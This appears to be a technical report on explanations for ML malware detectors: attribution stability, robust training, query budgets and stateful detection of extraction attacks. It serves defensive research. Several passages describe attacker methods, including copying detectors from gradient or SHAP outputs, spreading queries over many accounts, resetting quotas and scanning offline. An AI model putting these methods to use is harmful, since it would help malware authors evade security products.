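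*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) made small changes, at strengths of 0.005, 0.010 and 0.020, to the inputs of three intrusion detectors for connected devices. As the changes grew, the overlap of the top five features and the agreement in ranking fell for all three detectors. The size of the attributions drifted more for attack traffic than for harmless traffic, but whether ranking and top-five overlap were also less stable for attacks depended on the model. The paper had only three missed attacks per model to examine, too few to draw conclusions about the cases where a misleading explanation would be most dangerous.

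A maker should therefore run its own test using edits that malware authors use. For each flagged file, it can produce many variants that still run and get the same verdict, then count how many of the original top five features remain in each explanation. The worst variant matters more than the average one, because an attacker needs only one that changes the explanation. The maker should also check fidelity, since a stable explanation can still be useless.

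### What smoothing costs

More noise makes the explanation steadier but less specific to the file. For the toy file with packing 1 and injection 3, the gradient attributions stay at 1 and 0 with σ = 0.2, but become 0.76 and 0.24 with σ = 2, where much of the explanation describes noisy copies that are very unlike the file. Smoothed Integrated Gradients attributions also add up to the copies' average score minus the baseline's score, so they no longer account exactly for the score the analyst sees.

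This loss can be negligible on photographs. Wang and Kong placed several images in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right one. The result was 0.402 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.409 and 0.411 for two smoothed versions. A slightly noisy photograph still shows the same object, so this result may not carry over to malware features.

Smoothing also multiplies the computing time by the number of copies. The table shows the resulting times, based on those Warnecke and colleagues measured on an Android detector and assuming an ordinary processor that handles one copy at a time.

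| Method | One explanation | 300 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.008 s | 2.4 s | 14 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 s | 33 s | 3 hours |
| SHAP | 9.1 s | 46 minutes | 11 days |

Newer hardware and batch processing would shorten these times a lot, but a vendor would probably still smooth explanations only when an analyst opens an alert, and compute certificates only for a few important files.

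Smoothing doesn't reliably reduce leakage. With a linear detector it changes nothing, because every copy of the file has the same gradient. Near a bend in the detector's function, it can reveal more than the raw gradient does. For file A, the raw gradient shows only that packing matters, while the smoothed gradient shows that injection matters too. An attacker given noisy explanations would have to average many of them to get a clear result, but a product that smooths its explanations does this averaging for him.

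The earlier results on SmoothGrad and dropout support the same conclusion, so a maker that adds smoothing to resist manipulation should repeat its extraction and inversion tests with smoothing on.

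## Training the detector for stable attributions

Smoothing leaves the detector unchanged and averages its attributions over many copies of a file. The maker can instead train the detector so that its attributions hardly change. This takes extra computing during each training run rather than at every request, and it worked far better than smoothing in the photograph test from the previous section. However, changing the detector can make it worse at detecting malware.

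### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that minimize the average classification loss, a number that is high when the model is confidently wrong. Training for stable attributions adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\tilde x\in A(x)}D\bigl(g(f_\theta,x),\,g(f_\theta,\tilde x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here L is the classification loss for a file x with correct label y, A(x) is the set of allowed changes to the file, and D measures how much the attributions g change. The weight λ sets how much stability matters. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, but if λ is very large, the best solution is a detector that gives every file the same score, since its attributions never change.

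The penalty doesn't guarantee anything about a particular file. Training lowers the average penalty across files, so a few files can still have very unstable attributions. The software can also only search for the worst change to a file, and a better search may find a worse one. Baniecki and Biecek list two methods that certify a neural network's explanations, but the tests used financial records and images. Their survey's table lists no security dataset for any defense, although the survey includes an attack on explanations for PDF files, Android apps and network traffic.

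### Penalizing curvature

The two-signal detector's explanation flips between packing and injection because its score has a sharp bend where the signals are equal. Suppose the maker replaces the minimum of packing p and injection q with a rounded version:

$$f(p,q) = -\tfrac{1}{5}\ln\bigl(e^{-5p}+e^{-5q}\bigr)$$

File A's gradient attributions change from 1 and 0 to 0.51 and 0.49, and file B's become 0.49 and 0.51. Smoothing had about the same effect but needed hundreds of gradients, while the rounded detector needs only one. Both files' scores fall from 1.00 to 0.87, so the maker has to set a new threshold.

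The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, measures this curvature. If its size is at most H everywhere between two inputs, the gradient can't change by more than H times the distance between them. Penalizing curvature therefore makes gradients steadier.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compares several ways to reduce curvature. It measures how far an attacker could turn the attribution vector, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (a complete reversal). The table shows the results for one neural network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object.

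| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity to attack | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | None |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | About 4 times as slow |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 | Extra passes through the network |
| Rounded bends from the start | 75% | 0.10 | None |
| Rounded bends added after training | 10% | 0.00 | None |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | None |

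The network with bends rounded after training has perfectly stable attributions, but its accuracy is no better than guessing.

A higher learning rate is the most attractive option. It makes training take larger steps, which tend not to settle on sharply curved solutions. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that this should also reduce the model's curvature with respect to its input, but only under idealized assumptions and on average. A maker with a neural detector can easily try several learning rates before attempting anything more complicated. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate can make a transformer's attention weights less stable, so it may not help a product that shows those weights as its explanation.

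### Preserving the ranking

Analysts who see a top-5 list care more about the order of the features than about the exact numbers. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two attribution vectors r and r′ agree on the order of their d features:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(r_i-r_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(r'_i-r'_j)$$

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if every pair of features keeps its order and −1 if every pair is reversed. It changes in jumps, so training can't follow its gradient. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022), which came before the paper on smoothing, proposes using cosine similarity instead.

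Suppose four features have attributions of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). An attack that changes them to (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) preserves their order, while one that changes them to (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2) swaps the first two features and the last two. Every number moves by 0.1 in both cases, so a penalty on distance is the same for both attacks. Cosine similarity differs between them (0.994 and 0.933), as does Kendall's correlation (1 and 0.33).

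Wang and Kong prove that a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected Kendall correlation, if the attributions aren't negative and a particular sequence of swaps and reductions connects the vectors being compared. The result holds on average, so a single file can still have a high cosine and a low Kendall correlation. If an attack changes (0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03), the cosine is 0.9995 but Kendall's correlation is 0. When one feature dominates, an attacker can reorder the others with little effect on the cosine.

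Their training objective adds λ(1 − cosine) to the loss, where the cosine measures how similar the Integrated Gradients are before and after an attack. They added this term to methods that already train on attacked images. With one of these methods, TRADES, it raised the share of features that stayed on the top-feature list after an attack from 57% to 81% on pictures of clothing, but only from 78% to 80% on small color photographs. An ordinary network kept 47% on the photographs, so most of the improvement there came from TRADES. The list for each photograph held 1,000 of its 3,072 values, so two random lists would already overlap by about a third.

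The penalty didn't always help. With standard adversarial training, it slightly reduced the surviving share on handwritten digits, from 34.4% to 33.4%. On the clothing pictures, it raised the share but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 90% to 81%. Accuracy improved in most of the other comparisons, but Wang and Kong don't report the accuracy of an ordinary network, so the full effect on accuracy is unknown.

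### Building in prior knowledge

A maker may know that some features shouldn't matter. The PDF detector described earlier, for example, relied partly on the number of US-letter-sized boxes. The maker could penalize the squared gradient for such features during training, so that the detector learns to use other features.

This can go wrong if the detector satisfies the penalty without ignoring the feature. It could learn a score that levels off, as in the first section's one-input example, so that the gradient is 0 while the feature still affects the score. It could also switch to another feature correlated with the forbidden one. If the maker is sure that a feature is irrelevant, deleting it is safer.

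Other priors concern how the attributions are distributed. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) describes networks that compute Shapley values as part of their prediction, so training can penalize those values directly. One penalty favors explanations with few features. Another limits the largest attribution so that no single feature becomes too important. The paper suggests this second penalty for systems in which an attacker could tamper with individual sensors.

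*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) combines a penalty on differences between the SHAP values of similar inputs with a penalty on the entropy of the SHAP values, which is higher when they are spread more evenly. Four equal attributions have an entropy of 2 bits, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% have 1.36 bits. The entropy penalty is therefore lower for the uneven explanation, which is easier to read, though the even one may be better for resisting evasion.

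### Spreading the weight over more features

Suppose a linear detector gives each feature of an Android app a fixed weight and flags any app whose weights add up to 0 or more. A malicious app has 12 features whose weights total 6.0. Three other features, common in harmless apps, have weights of −3.0, −2.0 and −1.5. An attacker who adds those three brings the total to −0.5 and evades detection.

Now suppose the maker retrains the detector with every weight limited to between −0.25 and 0.25. The app scores at most 3.0, so the detector is less confident. But even if it scores exactly 3.0, adding 12 features only brings it down to 0, which the detector still flags. The attacker needs at least 13. In general, the number n of features he must change satisfies

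$$n > \frac{s - t}{u},$$

where s is the app's score, t the threshold and u the largest weight. This is a real guarantee about the verdict, and it holds even if the maker publishes every weight. Making all the weights smaller isn't enough, because the score shrinks with them. The maker has to reduce the largest weight relative to the score.

The guarantee is measured in features, though, and one edit can change many of them. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) describes attacks that transplant code from harmless apps into malware, where a single fragment can add several features. The paper cites a study in which this method produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four setups tested.

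### The Android malware study

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether evenly spread attributions correlate with resistance to evasion. They used the Drebin dataset, which has 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract dataset, which has 116,993 harmless and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission, system call or network address.

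They trained five classifiers: logistic regression, ridge regression, a linear support-vector machine (SVM), a nonlinear SVM (SVM-RBF), and Sec-SVM, which limits each weight as in the example above. The attacker knew the whole model but could only add features, since removing them might break the malware.

One of their two measures of evenness divides the total size of the m attributions by m times the largest:

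$$\mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sum_i |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

The other, E₁, is based on the top k features' share of the total, averaged over every k. Both equal 1 when all attributions are the same size. For shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, E₁ is 0.40 and E₂ is 0.36.

With Integrated Gradients, the correlation between E₁ and an app's robustness ranged from 0.47 to 0.89 on Drebin and from 0.18 to 0.88 on Tesseract. It was highest for SVM-RBF and lowest for ridge regression on both datasets. Plain gradients were unreliable. A linear model's gradient is the same for every app, so it can't show which apps are more robust, and for SVM-RBF on Tesseract the correlation was −0.78. An attacker had to add more than 20 features on average to evade Sec-SVM, whose detection rate without an attack was "slightly" lower than the other models'.

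The correlation can help a maker choose between detectors without running a slow attack on each one, but it doesn't make evenness a defense. An explanation covers only the features an app already has, so it misses those an attacker might add. Suppose a malicious app has 12 features, each with a weight of 0.25, so its evenness is 1, the maximum. If the detector gives a weight of −4.0 to some feature the app lacks, adding that one feature is enough to evade detection. Sec-SVM prevents this by limiting all the weights, whether or not they appear in an explanation. Melis and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for unevenness to the training objective, but they leave this to future work and didn't test whether it would help.

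### Spread weights make poor short lists

When a detector spreads its weight across more features, a short list of them explains less of the verdict. For one malicious app in the study, which sent text messages to premium-rate numbers, the top ten features held 62% of the total attribution under SVM-RBF and 34% under Sec-SVM. The top five held 42% and 17%, respectively. For another app, Sec-SVM's top ten held no more than about 9%.

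The order of the features also loses its meaning, because Sec-SVM's top ten for the first app ranged only from 3.39% to 3.51% in importance. Five of the ten were names of the app's own components, such as "Checker", which reveal less about its behavior than a permission to send text messages does.

Near-ties like these make the list easier to manipulate, even though the verdict is harder to change. The attacker can add features that the detector scores as suspicious but that an analyst would probably dismiss. In a linear detector, the existing features keep their attributions, but the new features can displace them from the list.

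The maker can group related features, so that several weak signs of text-message fraud appear as one strong sign. For this kind of detector, an explanation by category makes more sense than a list of the top five individual features. The analyst should also see how much of the total attribution the explanation covers.

### Detectors whose score can't fall

Some recent malware research avoids the need for spread weights. Herzog and colleagues built MalSets, an Android detector whose score can't fall when an attacker adds features. It turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position. If two features have values of 3 and 1 in some position, the result is 3, and adding a feature with a value of 0 there leaves it at 3. The final step combines these maximums using only nonnegative weights, so added features can't lower the score.

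This guarantees that a flagged app stays flagged however many features the attacker adds, and none of the five kinds of attack in the study evaded MalSets. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that remove or disguise features, and it doesn't protect the explanation. If the product names the feature that set each maximum, an attacker can replace that name by adding a feature with a higher value. The score stays the same or rises, but the analyst sees the name of the feature the attacker added.

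The usual drawback of this design is that nothing can count as evidence that a file is harmless. A valid signature can't offset suspicious imports, so some harmless software looks as suspicious as malware. Herzog and colleagues cite a loss of about 13% in detection rate for an earlier detector of this kind. They report that, on apps from one market, MalSets keeps the robustness without that loss.

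*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows the trade-off between detection and robustness. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. A neural network built and trained for robustness withstood every attack but had an AUC of only 85.5%. A random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) with hand-chosen features had an AUC of 94.6% and withstood 98.5% of attacks. Choosing features that are hard to fake may therefore be more worthwhile than using a complicated penalty.

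Other security research has related but different goals. *TIF* (2025) trains Android detectors to rely on features that stay informative as malware changes over the years, but this doesn't stop an attacker from changing the attributions. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses SHAP values to tell manipulated network traffic from ordinary traffic. This method depends on manipulation leaving a recognizable pattern in the attributions, so a detector with very stable attributions could make it less effective.

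### Tree ensembles

Gradient penalties can't stabilize the attributions of a tree-based detector like EMBER's baseline. The detector's score changes in steps, so the penalty is 0 almost everywhere, however unstable the TreeSHAP values are. This rules out gradient penalties for many real products. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a review that found TreeSHAP to be the dominant way to explain ensemble detectors in industrial use.

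The maker can still prevent the trees from lowering the score when certain features appear, which gives the same protection against additions as MalSets, with the same drawback for harmless files. It can also add altered but working copies of malware to the training data. Or it can train several ensembles with different settings, compute TreeSHAP values for realistic variants of each test file, and keep the ensemble whose top features change least. Only the first option gives a guarantee, and it covers the verdict but not the explanation.

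### False alarms and retraining

The published accuracy figures don't show how much less accurate this training would make a scanner. Melis and colleagues compared detection rates at 1% false alarms, which would mean 10,000 alarms for every million harmless files. Anderson and Roth kept the false-alarm rate of EMBER's baseline under 0.1%. A detector that is slightly worse at 1% could be much worse at 0.1%, so the maker should choose the false-alarm rate it can tolerate and measure how much malware the retrained detector misses at that rate.

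Training time matters most for products that need frequent updates. If a training run takes 10 hours, an explicit penalty that quadruples the training time raises that to 40 hours. Trying three values of λ one after another would then take 120 hours, or five days.

Each update to the detector can also change its explanations. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it compares an altered file with the original under one version of the detector, not the same file under two versions. An analyst who reopens an old alert after an update may find different reasons for the same verdict, even though the file hasn't changed. The maker can avoid this confusion by storing the original explanation with the alert and showing which version of the detector produced it.

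## Setting query budgets and rate limits

Stable attributions can still reveal how a detector works to anyone who collects enough of them. The maker can limit this with a query budget, which caps how many requests one party may make, and a rate limit, which caps how fast they may make them. Researchers also use "query budget" to mean the number of requests an attack needs. A limit that works for verdicts can be far too high for explanations, because some attacks need far fewer explanations than verdicts.

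### How many answers a copy takes

Returning gradients saves an attacker the most requests when the detector is linear. If a linear detector has 2,351 weights, each score gives an attacker one equation, so he needs 2,351 scores to work out all the weights. At 500 requests a day, he finishes on the fifth day, but he needs only one request if the product also returns the gradient.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* extends this to a neural network with one hidden layer of h units. The attacker requests gradients at points along a line and keeps halving the interval until he finds a point where the gradient jumps. The jump reveals one unit's weights except for their sign, and a few more requests settle the signs. Reconstructing the whole network takes O(h log h) requests, so the number grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of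 input features.

By the proof's constants, 4,000 to 5,000 requests give an attacker who sees gradients a 90% chance of success against a network with 100 hidden units. With 2,351 features, such a network has 235,200 weights, so an attacker who sees only scores needs at least that many requests. The proof assumes that the gradients are exact and that no unit's weights are a combination of the others'. In the paper's experiments, gradients reduced the number of requests about a hundredfold for simple image networks but only about tenfold for two deeper ones.

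*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) studies an attacker who has no data of his own and copies a model by querying it with inputs from a generator. Gradient explanations help him find inputs on which his copy and the target model disagree. Oksuz and colleagues report that the copy reached 81% accuracy on small color photographs after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for an earlier attack without explanations.

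This eightfold saving may be overstated. The earlier attack reached 80.6% after 20 million queries when Miura and colleagues reran it, but its inventors had reported 88.1%. MEGEX needed at most 10 million queries to pass 88.1%, so the saving against the stronger result is at least twofold but could be well below eightfold. Explanations did not reduce the number of queries needed on photographs of house numbers.

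Attacks on small models can take far fewer queries. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) used LIME and SHAP explanations to choose which features to change in the next query. With 100 queries, the attack produced a close copy of a simple 30-feature breast-cancer classifier.

The table shows how long these attacks would take with a quota of 500 requests a day per account.

| Target and type of answer | Queries needed | One account | 50 accounts |
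|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradients | 10 | First day | First day |
| Handwritten digits, predictions only | 1,000 | 2 days | First day |
| Breast cancer, LIME or SHAP | 100 | First day | First day |
| Color photographs, gradients | 100 | First day | First day |
| Color photographs, predictions only | 10,000 | 20 days | First day |
| Color photographs without own data, gradients | 2.5 million | 14 years | 100 days |
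| Color photographs without own data, predictions only | 20 million | 110 years | 2.2 years |

These results are fairly old, hard to compare, and not from production malware detectors. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared, because the attackers had different data, outputs and knowledge of the target.

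Copying a real antivirus engine is probably harder. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) points out that these engines return only "benign" or "malware", so copying attacks lose a lot of information. Even a copy that usually agrees with the engine may not reveal exactly which bytes trigger a detection.

### When explanations don't speed up the attack

When an attack needs few queries, the explanations may not be the reason. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of the AUTOLYCUS attack separately on six datasets and five types of model, with a limit of 100 or 1,000 queries. Choosing features by their SHAP ranking worked no better on average than choosing them at random.

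LIME explanations did help the attacker copy the target model, because the explanations include the values at which LIME divides each feature's range into bins. Using these values raised the copy's agreement with the target by 6.7 percentage points on average, and by 41 points in the best case. But by default, LIME takes these values from the quartiles of its background data, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without the explanations.

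For one crop classifier, the copy agreed with the target 39% of the time without explanations or bins, and 80% of the time with the service's LIME explanations. Without explanations, agreement was 82% when the attacker used bins he had calculated, and 92% when he also used a better search.

A quota on scores might have stopped this attacker, but a quota on explanations wouldn't have. The result is limited because he saw the target's probabilities, had suitable data and knew the type of model. His method also did slightly worse than AUTOLYCUS on the two datasets with no numeric features. That matters for detectors whose features are all yes-or-no, like the Android ones in the previous section.

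A strict quota can also make each explanation more useful to an attacker. In tests on models that classify graphs, *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) found that explanations helped attackers more when they had fewer queries.

### Working out a budget

The maker should start by attacking its own detector. For each form of answer, it can train copies of the detector on increasing numbers of answers and record how well each copy agrees with the original. It then decides how good a copy would have to be to cause harm. One sensible threshold is the point at which malware that evades the copy usually evades the product too.

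| Answer | Number needed for a harmful copy | Price in points |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Verdict and top-5 list | 50,000 | 20 |
| Verdict and full vector | 500 | 2,000 |

The maker next chooses a safety factor, because attackers may find better methods than the ones it tested. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), for example, describes an attack that copied image models with fewer than 2,500 queries and without the target's original data, which all earlier attacks with so few queries had required. A factor of 10 would cover an eightfold improvement like the one reported for MEGEX but not the hundredfold difference between predictions and gradients, so the maker has to test the form of explanation it will release.

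The maker also has to decide how long old answers stay useful to an attacker. A new version of the detector shouldn't automatically reset the count, because a copy of the old version may still agree with the new one on most files. If answers stay useful for 100 days, the budget for that period is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N_j} \le \frac{1}{s},$$

where n_j is the number of answers of type j that a customer receives, N_j is the number an attack needs, and s is the safety factor.

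With s = 10, a customer could have 1,000 verdicts or 50 top-5 lists a day. A single quota of 500 requests a day is strict enough for verdicts but allows ten times too many top-5 lists. A customer who uses 500 verdicts a day can also have 25 top-5 lists a day, because 50,000/1,000,000 + 2,500/50,000 = 0.1.

With the point values in the table, this becomes an allowance of 1,000 points a day. The 500 verdicts use 500 points in total, as do the 25 lists, while one full vector uses two days' allowance. An attacker then gains nothing by switching to a more detailed form. The formula assumes that progress from different kinds of answers is additive, so the maker should also test an attacker who combines them.

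Without such tests, the maker could set prices by the capacities calculated earlier, but these also count information that an attack can't use.

Explanations should also have their own limit within the total. A customer's software may need verdicts on hundreds of uploads a day, while the customer's analysts read only a few dozen explanations. If verdicts and explanations share one limit, an attacker can use all of it to request explanations. Reopening a stored explanation should not count toward the limit, since it reveals nothing new.

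A security product can require computing work for each query instead of deducting from a quota. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) made users' computers solve a puzzle before they could read a prediction, with harder puzzles for queries that revealed more. This increased attackers' computing work by up to 100 times, but at most doubled it for regular users. The method would suit analysts better than a hard cutoff, but it was designed for predictions, so a product's maker would have to adapt it to explanations. Attackers could also avoid the extra work by running the puzzles on other people's hacked computers.

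Query budgets do little to stop attacks that need few queries. The attacks that reconstruct a submitted file worked with 100 queries, which this customer could make in four days. Someone who wants to know why the scanner caught his malware may need only one list.

### What a scanning service publishes

VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* lists limits of 500 requests a day and 4 a minute for free accounts. At 4 requests a minute, an account uses up its daily quota in just over two hours. Daily quotas reset at midnight UTC, according to VirusTotal's *How consumption quotas are handled*, so a user can make 1,000 requests in a little over four hours around midnight. Paying customers' limits depend on their license.

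The paid service also returns more detail, including reports on what a file did when it ran. VirusTotal's *Understanding Consumption* states that one call usually uses one request from the quota. Customers who get more detail can therefore get higher limits, whereas a budget based on leakage would give them lower ones. This makes sense for VirusTotal's business, and most of the extra detail describes the file rather than a detector's reasoning, but a maker can't take these quotas as evidence of how many attributions are safe to release.

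### Many accounts

With a single quota of 500 queries a day per account and a top-5 list in every answer, 50 accounts would collect the 50,000 lists needed for a copy in two days. Under the points system, each account can collect 0.1% of those lists per day, so the same 50 accounts would need 20 days.

Ten accounts would take 100 days, which is how long the answers stay useful. A safety factor of 10 therefore protects against ten accounts or against an attack that is ten times as efficient, but not both. To withstand 50 accounts and keep the full safety factor, the maker would have to cut each customer's allowance to 20 points a day. That is enough for one top-5 list and no other verdicts, and few customers would pay for it.

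VirusTotal forbids registering several accounts to get around its limits, and members of a group share one quota. A shared quota stops a customer from multiplying its allowance by adding users, but it doesn't stop an attacker who sets up several companies. Real customers can also pool their answers, or one can resell its unused allowance to a stranger, which looks like heavy use by an ordinary customer in the vendor's records.

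*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defenses against copying analyze one account at a time. The maker can compare requests across accounts for similarity, as the next section explains, and can also make accounts more expensive. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) suggests charging upfront for more than 100,000 queries, so that spreading an attack over many accounts is no longer worth the money. The paper acknowledges that this excludes customers who can't afford the upfront charge.

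In the example, if a license costs $3,000, the ten accounts cost the attacker $30,000. That may deter a small criminal group but probably not a competitor or a government. Free trials cost almost nothing, so they shouldn't include explanations. Attackers can also avoid the license fee by using stolen customer accounts.

### Detectors that run on the attacker's computer

A maker can enforce a budget only on requests that pass through its own servers. Many security products also run a detector on the customer's computer so that detection works offline. An attacker can install the product, disconnect the computer and scan as many files as he likes. At ten files a second, he would have a million verdicts in 28 hours. If the product counts its own scans, he can restore the computer from a backup to reset the count.

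If the product computes explanations as well as verdicts locally, an attacker can collect both without limit. The maker should therefore compute explanations on its servers, as Sophos does, so that it can count them. The attacker can still train a copy of the model on local verdicts, or try to read the model out of the installed software.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an attacker who has a copy of the model can study it outside the service's usage limits. Query budgets then no longer limit him.

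### When analysts need more

A budget harms analysts most during an incident. Suppose a customer is allowed 25 top-5 lists a day and normally uses ten, but finds 400 suspicious files after a break-in. With a strict daily limit, its analysts would need 16 days to get all the explanations. VirusTotal's service returns an error when a quota runs out, but a security product could at least fall back to a category label, so that analysts still have some idea what to look for.

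Letting customers save unused lists would help more. This customer saves 15 a day and has more than 400 after four weeks, while its total for the 100 days stays at 2,500. An attacker can save lists too, which doesn't increase his total but lets him use it quickly, leaving the maker less time to notice. New customers would have nothing saved, and some of them buy a security product because they have just had a break-in.

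Customers will also ask the maker to lift the limit in an emergency. If an exemption allows 1,000 lists a day for three days, one customer can get 3,000, more than its normal total for 100 days. Seventeen accounts with such exemptions could collect enough lists in those three days to copy the detector.

Providers will find it hard to tell who deserves an exemption. *Caliber* (2026) assumes that a provider can't reliably separate copying from legitimate heavy use, because the two overlap in volume and type of query. VirusTotal invites people who submit hundreds of new files a day from a honeypot (a decoy computer that attracts attacks) to ask for a higher quota (*How can I have access to a higher quota?*). This is reasonable, since those files help the service, but a malware author who generates variants automatically could submit just as many.

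An exemption should therefore have a cap and an end date, and the maker should deduct the extra lists from the customer's later allowance. The maker can also restrict the extra lists to files that the product recorded on the customer's computers before the request. An attacker could plant files there in advance, but would have to choose them all before seeing any answers. That rules out methods like AUTOLYCUS, which use each answer to choose the next query. However, an intruder may still be bringing in new tools after the request, and analysts would have to use their normal allowance for these files, which are the ones they most urgently need to understand.

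## Detecting attacks in the query history

A query budget limits the number of requests, whatever they contain. An attacker who submits 20 versions of one program can stay well under the limit, even though the 20 files look alike. Stateful query detection keeps a history of requests and searches it for sequences typical of an attack. It has done well in several tests against attackers who see only verdicts or scores. Explanations make detection harder because they can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

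### How a history detector works

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) describe the parts of a stateful defense. A feature extractor turns each file into a compact description, and a query store keeps the descriptions of earlier files. A similarity test compares each new file with the store. If it finds too close a match, the product responds, for example by refusing to answer.

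*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the original version for image classifiers. It keeps a separate query history for each account. A neural network maps similar images to nearby points, and the defense flags a new image if its average distance to its 50 nearest neighbors in the account's history is below a threshold, so it can't flag an account that has made fewer than about 50 queries. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the defense would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images. After flagging an image, the defense bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay keeps the attacker from learning which query was flagged.

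*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each picture with earlier ones from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into overlapping windows of, say, 20 values, and combines each window with a secret number to compute a hash, a short code that is hard to turn back into the original. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint and rejects a query whose fingerprint shares too many of them with an earlier one. A small color picture has 3,053 such windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so on average only about 0.3 of the 50 hashes come from affected windows.

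Fingerprints like these should suit programs better than the Euclidean distances in the smoothing certificates. Inserting a byte leaves the content of most 20-byte windows unchanged, so their hashes stay the same, but repacking the program would change nearly all the hashes.

IIoT-SDA is a version for malware on industrial devices. *IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that it detected 93.1% of a wide range of attack examples. But a detection rate alone doesn't show how many honest customers the defense would block.

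| Defense | History covers | Similarity test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2019 defense | One account | Average distance to the 50 nearest queries | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | All accounts | Hashes shared with one earlier query | Rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA | One account | Distance to the 11 nearest queries | Rejects the query |

Whether the query store covers one account or all of them matters because an attacker can open several. The response to an alarm also matters. The 2019 defense clears its history each time it detects an attack, so in Li and colleagues' tests it flagged under 2% of an attacker's queries. Attackers who continued after being detected succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight usually flagged more than 90% of the queries, starting within the first two to six for most attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against it. In 2023, however, Feng and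 colleagues used adaptive attacks to raise success rates from near 0% to near 100% against the three defenses in the table and PIHA, another image defense.

### The signals in MalProtect

Malware authors can make large changes to a file without breaking it, so similarity alone is a weak signal. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) therefore combines six signals. The system represents each file as a list of features, each present or absent, and keeps one query history for all accounts. The table shows the signals for a made-up file with 66 features, which resembles an earlier query with 64.

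| Signal | This file | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Features that differ from the nearest earlier query | 6 | 60, the training average | 0.90 |
| 2. Most features shared with any earlier query | 62 | 25, the training average | 1.48 |
| 3A. Number of features | 66 | 55, the training average | 0.20 |
| 3B. Number of features | 66 | 88, the limit from the history | −0.25 |
| 4A. Reconstruction error | 0.12 | 0.10, the training maximum | 0.20 |
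| 4B. Reconstruction error | 0.12 | 0.08, the limit from the history | 0.50 |

Each score is the relative difference between the two numbers, with the sign reversed for signal 1 because a small distance is suspicious. The limits from the history are the mean plus three standard deviations.

Signal 2 is meant to catch an attacker who adds many unrelated features to make his queries look different. The malware still needs its core features to work, so these keep appearing. Signals 3A and 3B look for files padded with harmless features. Signals 4A and 4B use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the feature list and then rebuilds it. Files unlike those it was trained on are rebuilt less accurately, so they have a high reconstruction error.

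A small decision model, either logistic regression or a neural network, uses the six scores to detect whether there is an attack. Rashid and Such trained it on more than 1,000 simulated situations. They say each score lies between 0 and 1, but the printed formulas can give values outside that range, as in the example. A maker that copies the formulas has to decide how to rescale the scores.

Rashid and Such also used SHAP to explain the decision model and found that signal 4A influenced its decisions most on every dataset. They point out that an attacker could use this information to avoid detection, so a maker should keep explanations of its attack detector in-house.

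### How well MalProtect worked

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two sets of Android apps (AndroZoo and DREBIN) and one set of Windows programs (SLEIPNIR). They used between 5,560 and 19,696 files of each class, with 10,000 to 58,975 features. MalProtect protected six malware detectors, all already hardened against evasion. The attackers saw only verdicts and tried to make 229 to 234 malicious files per dataset pass as harmless.

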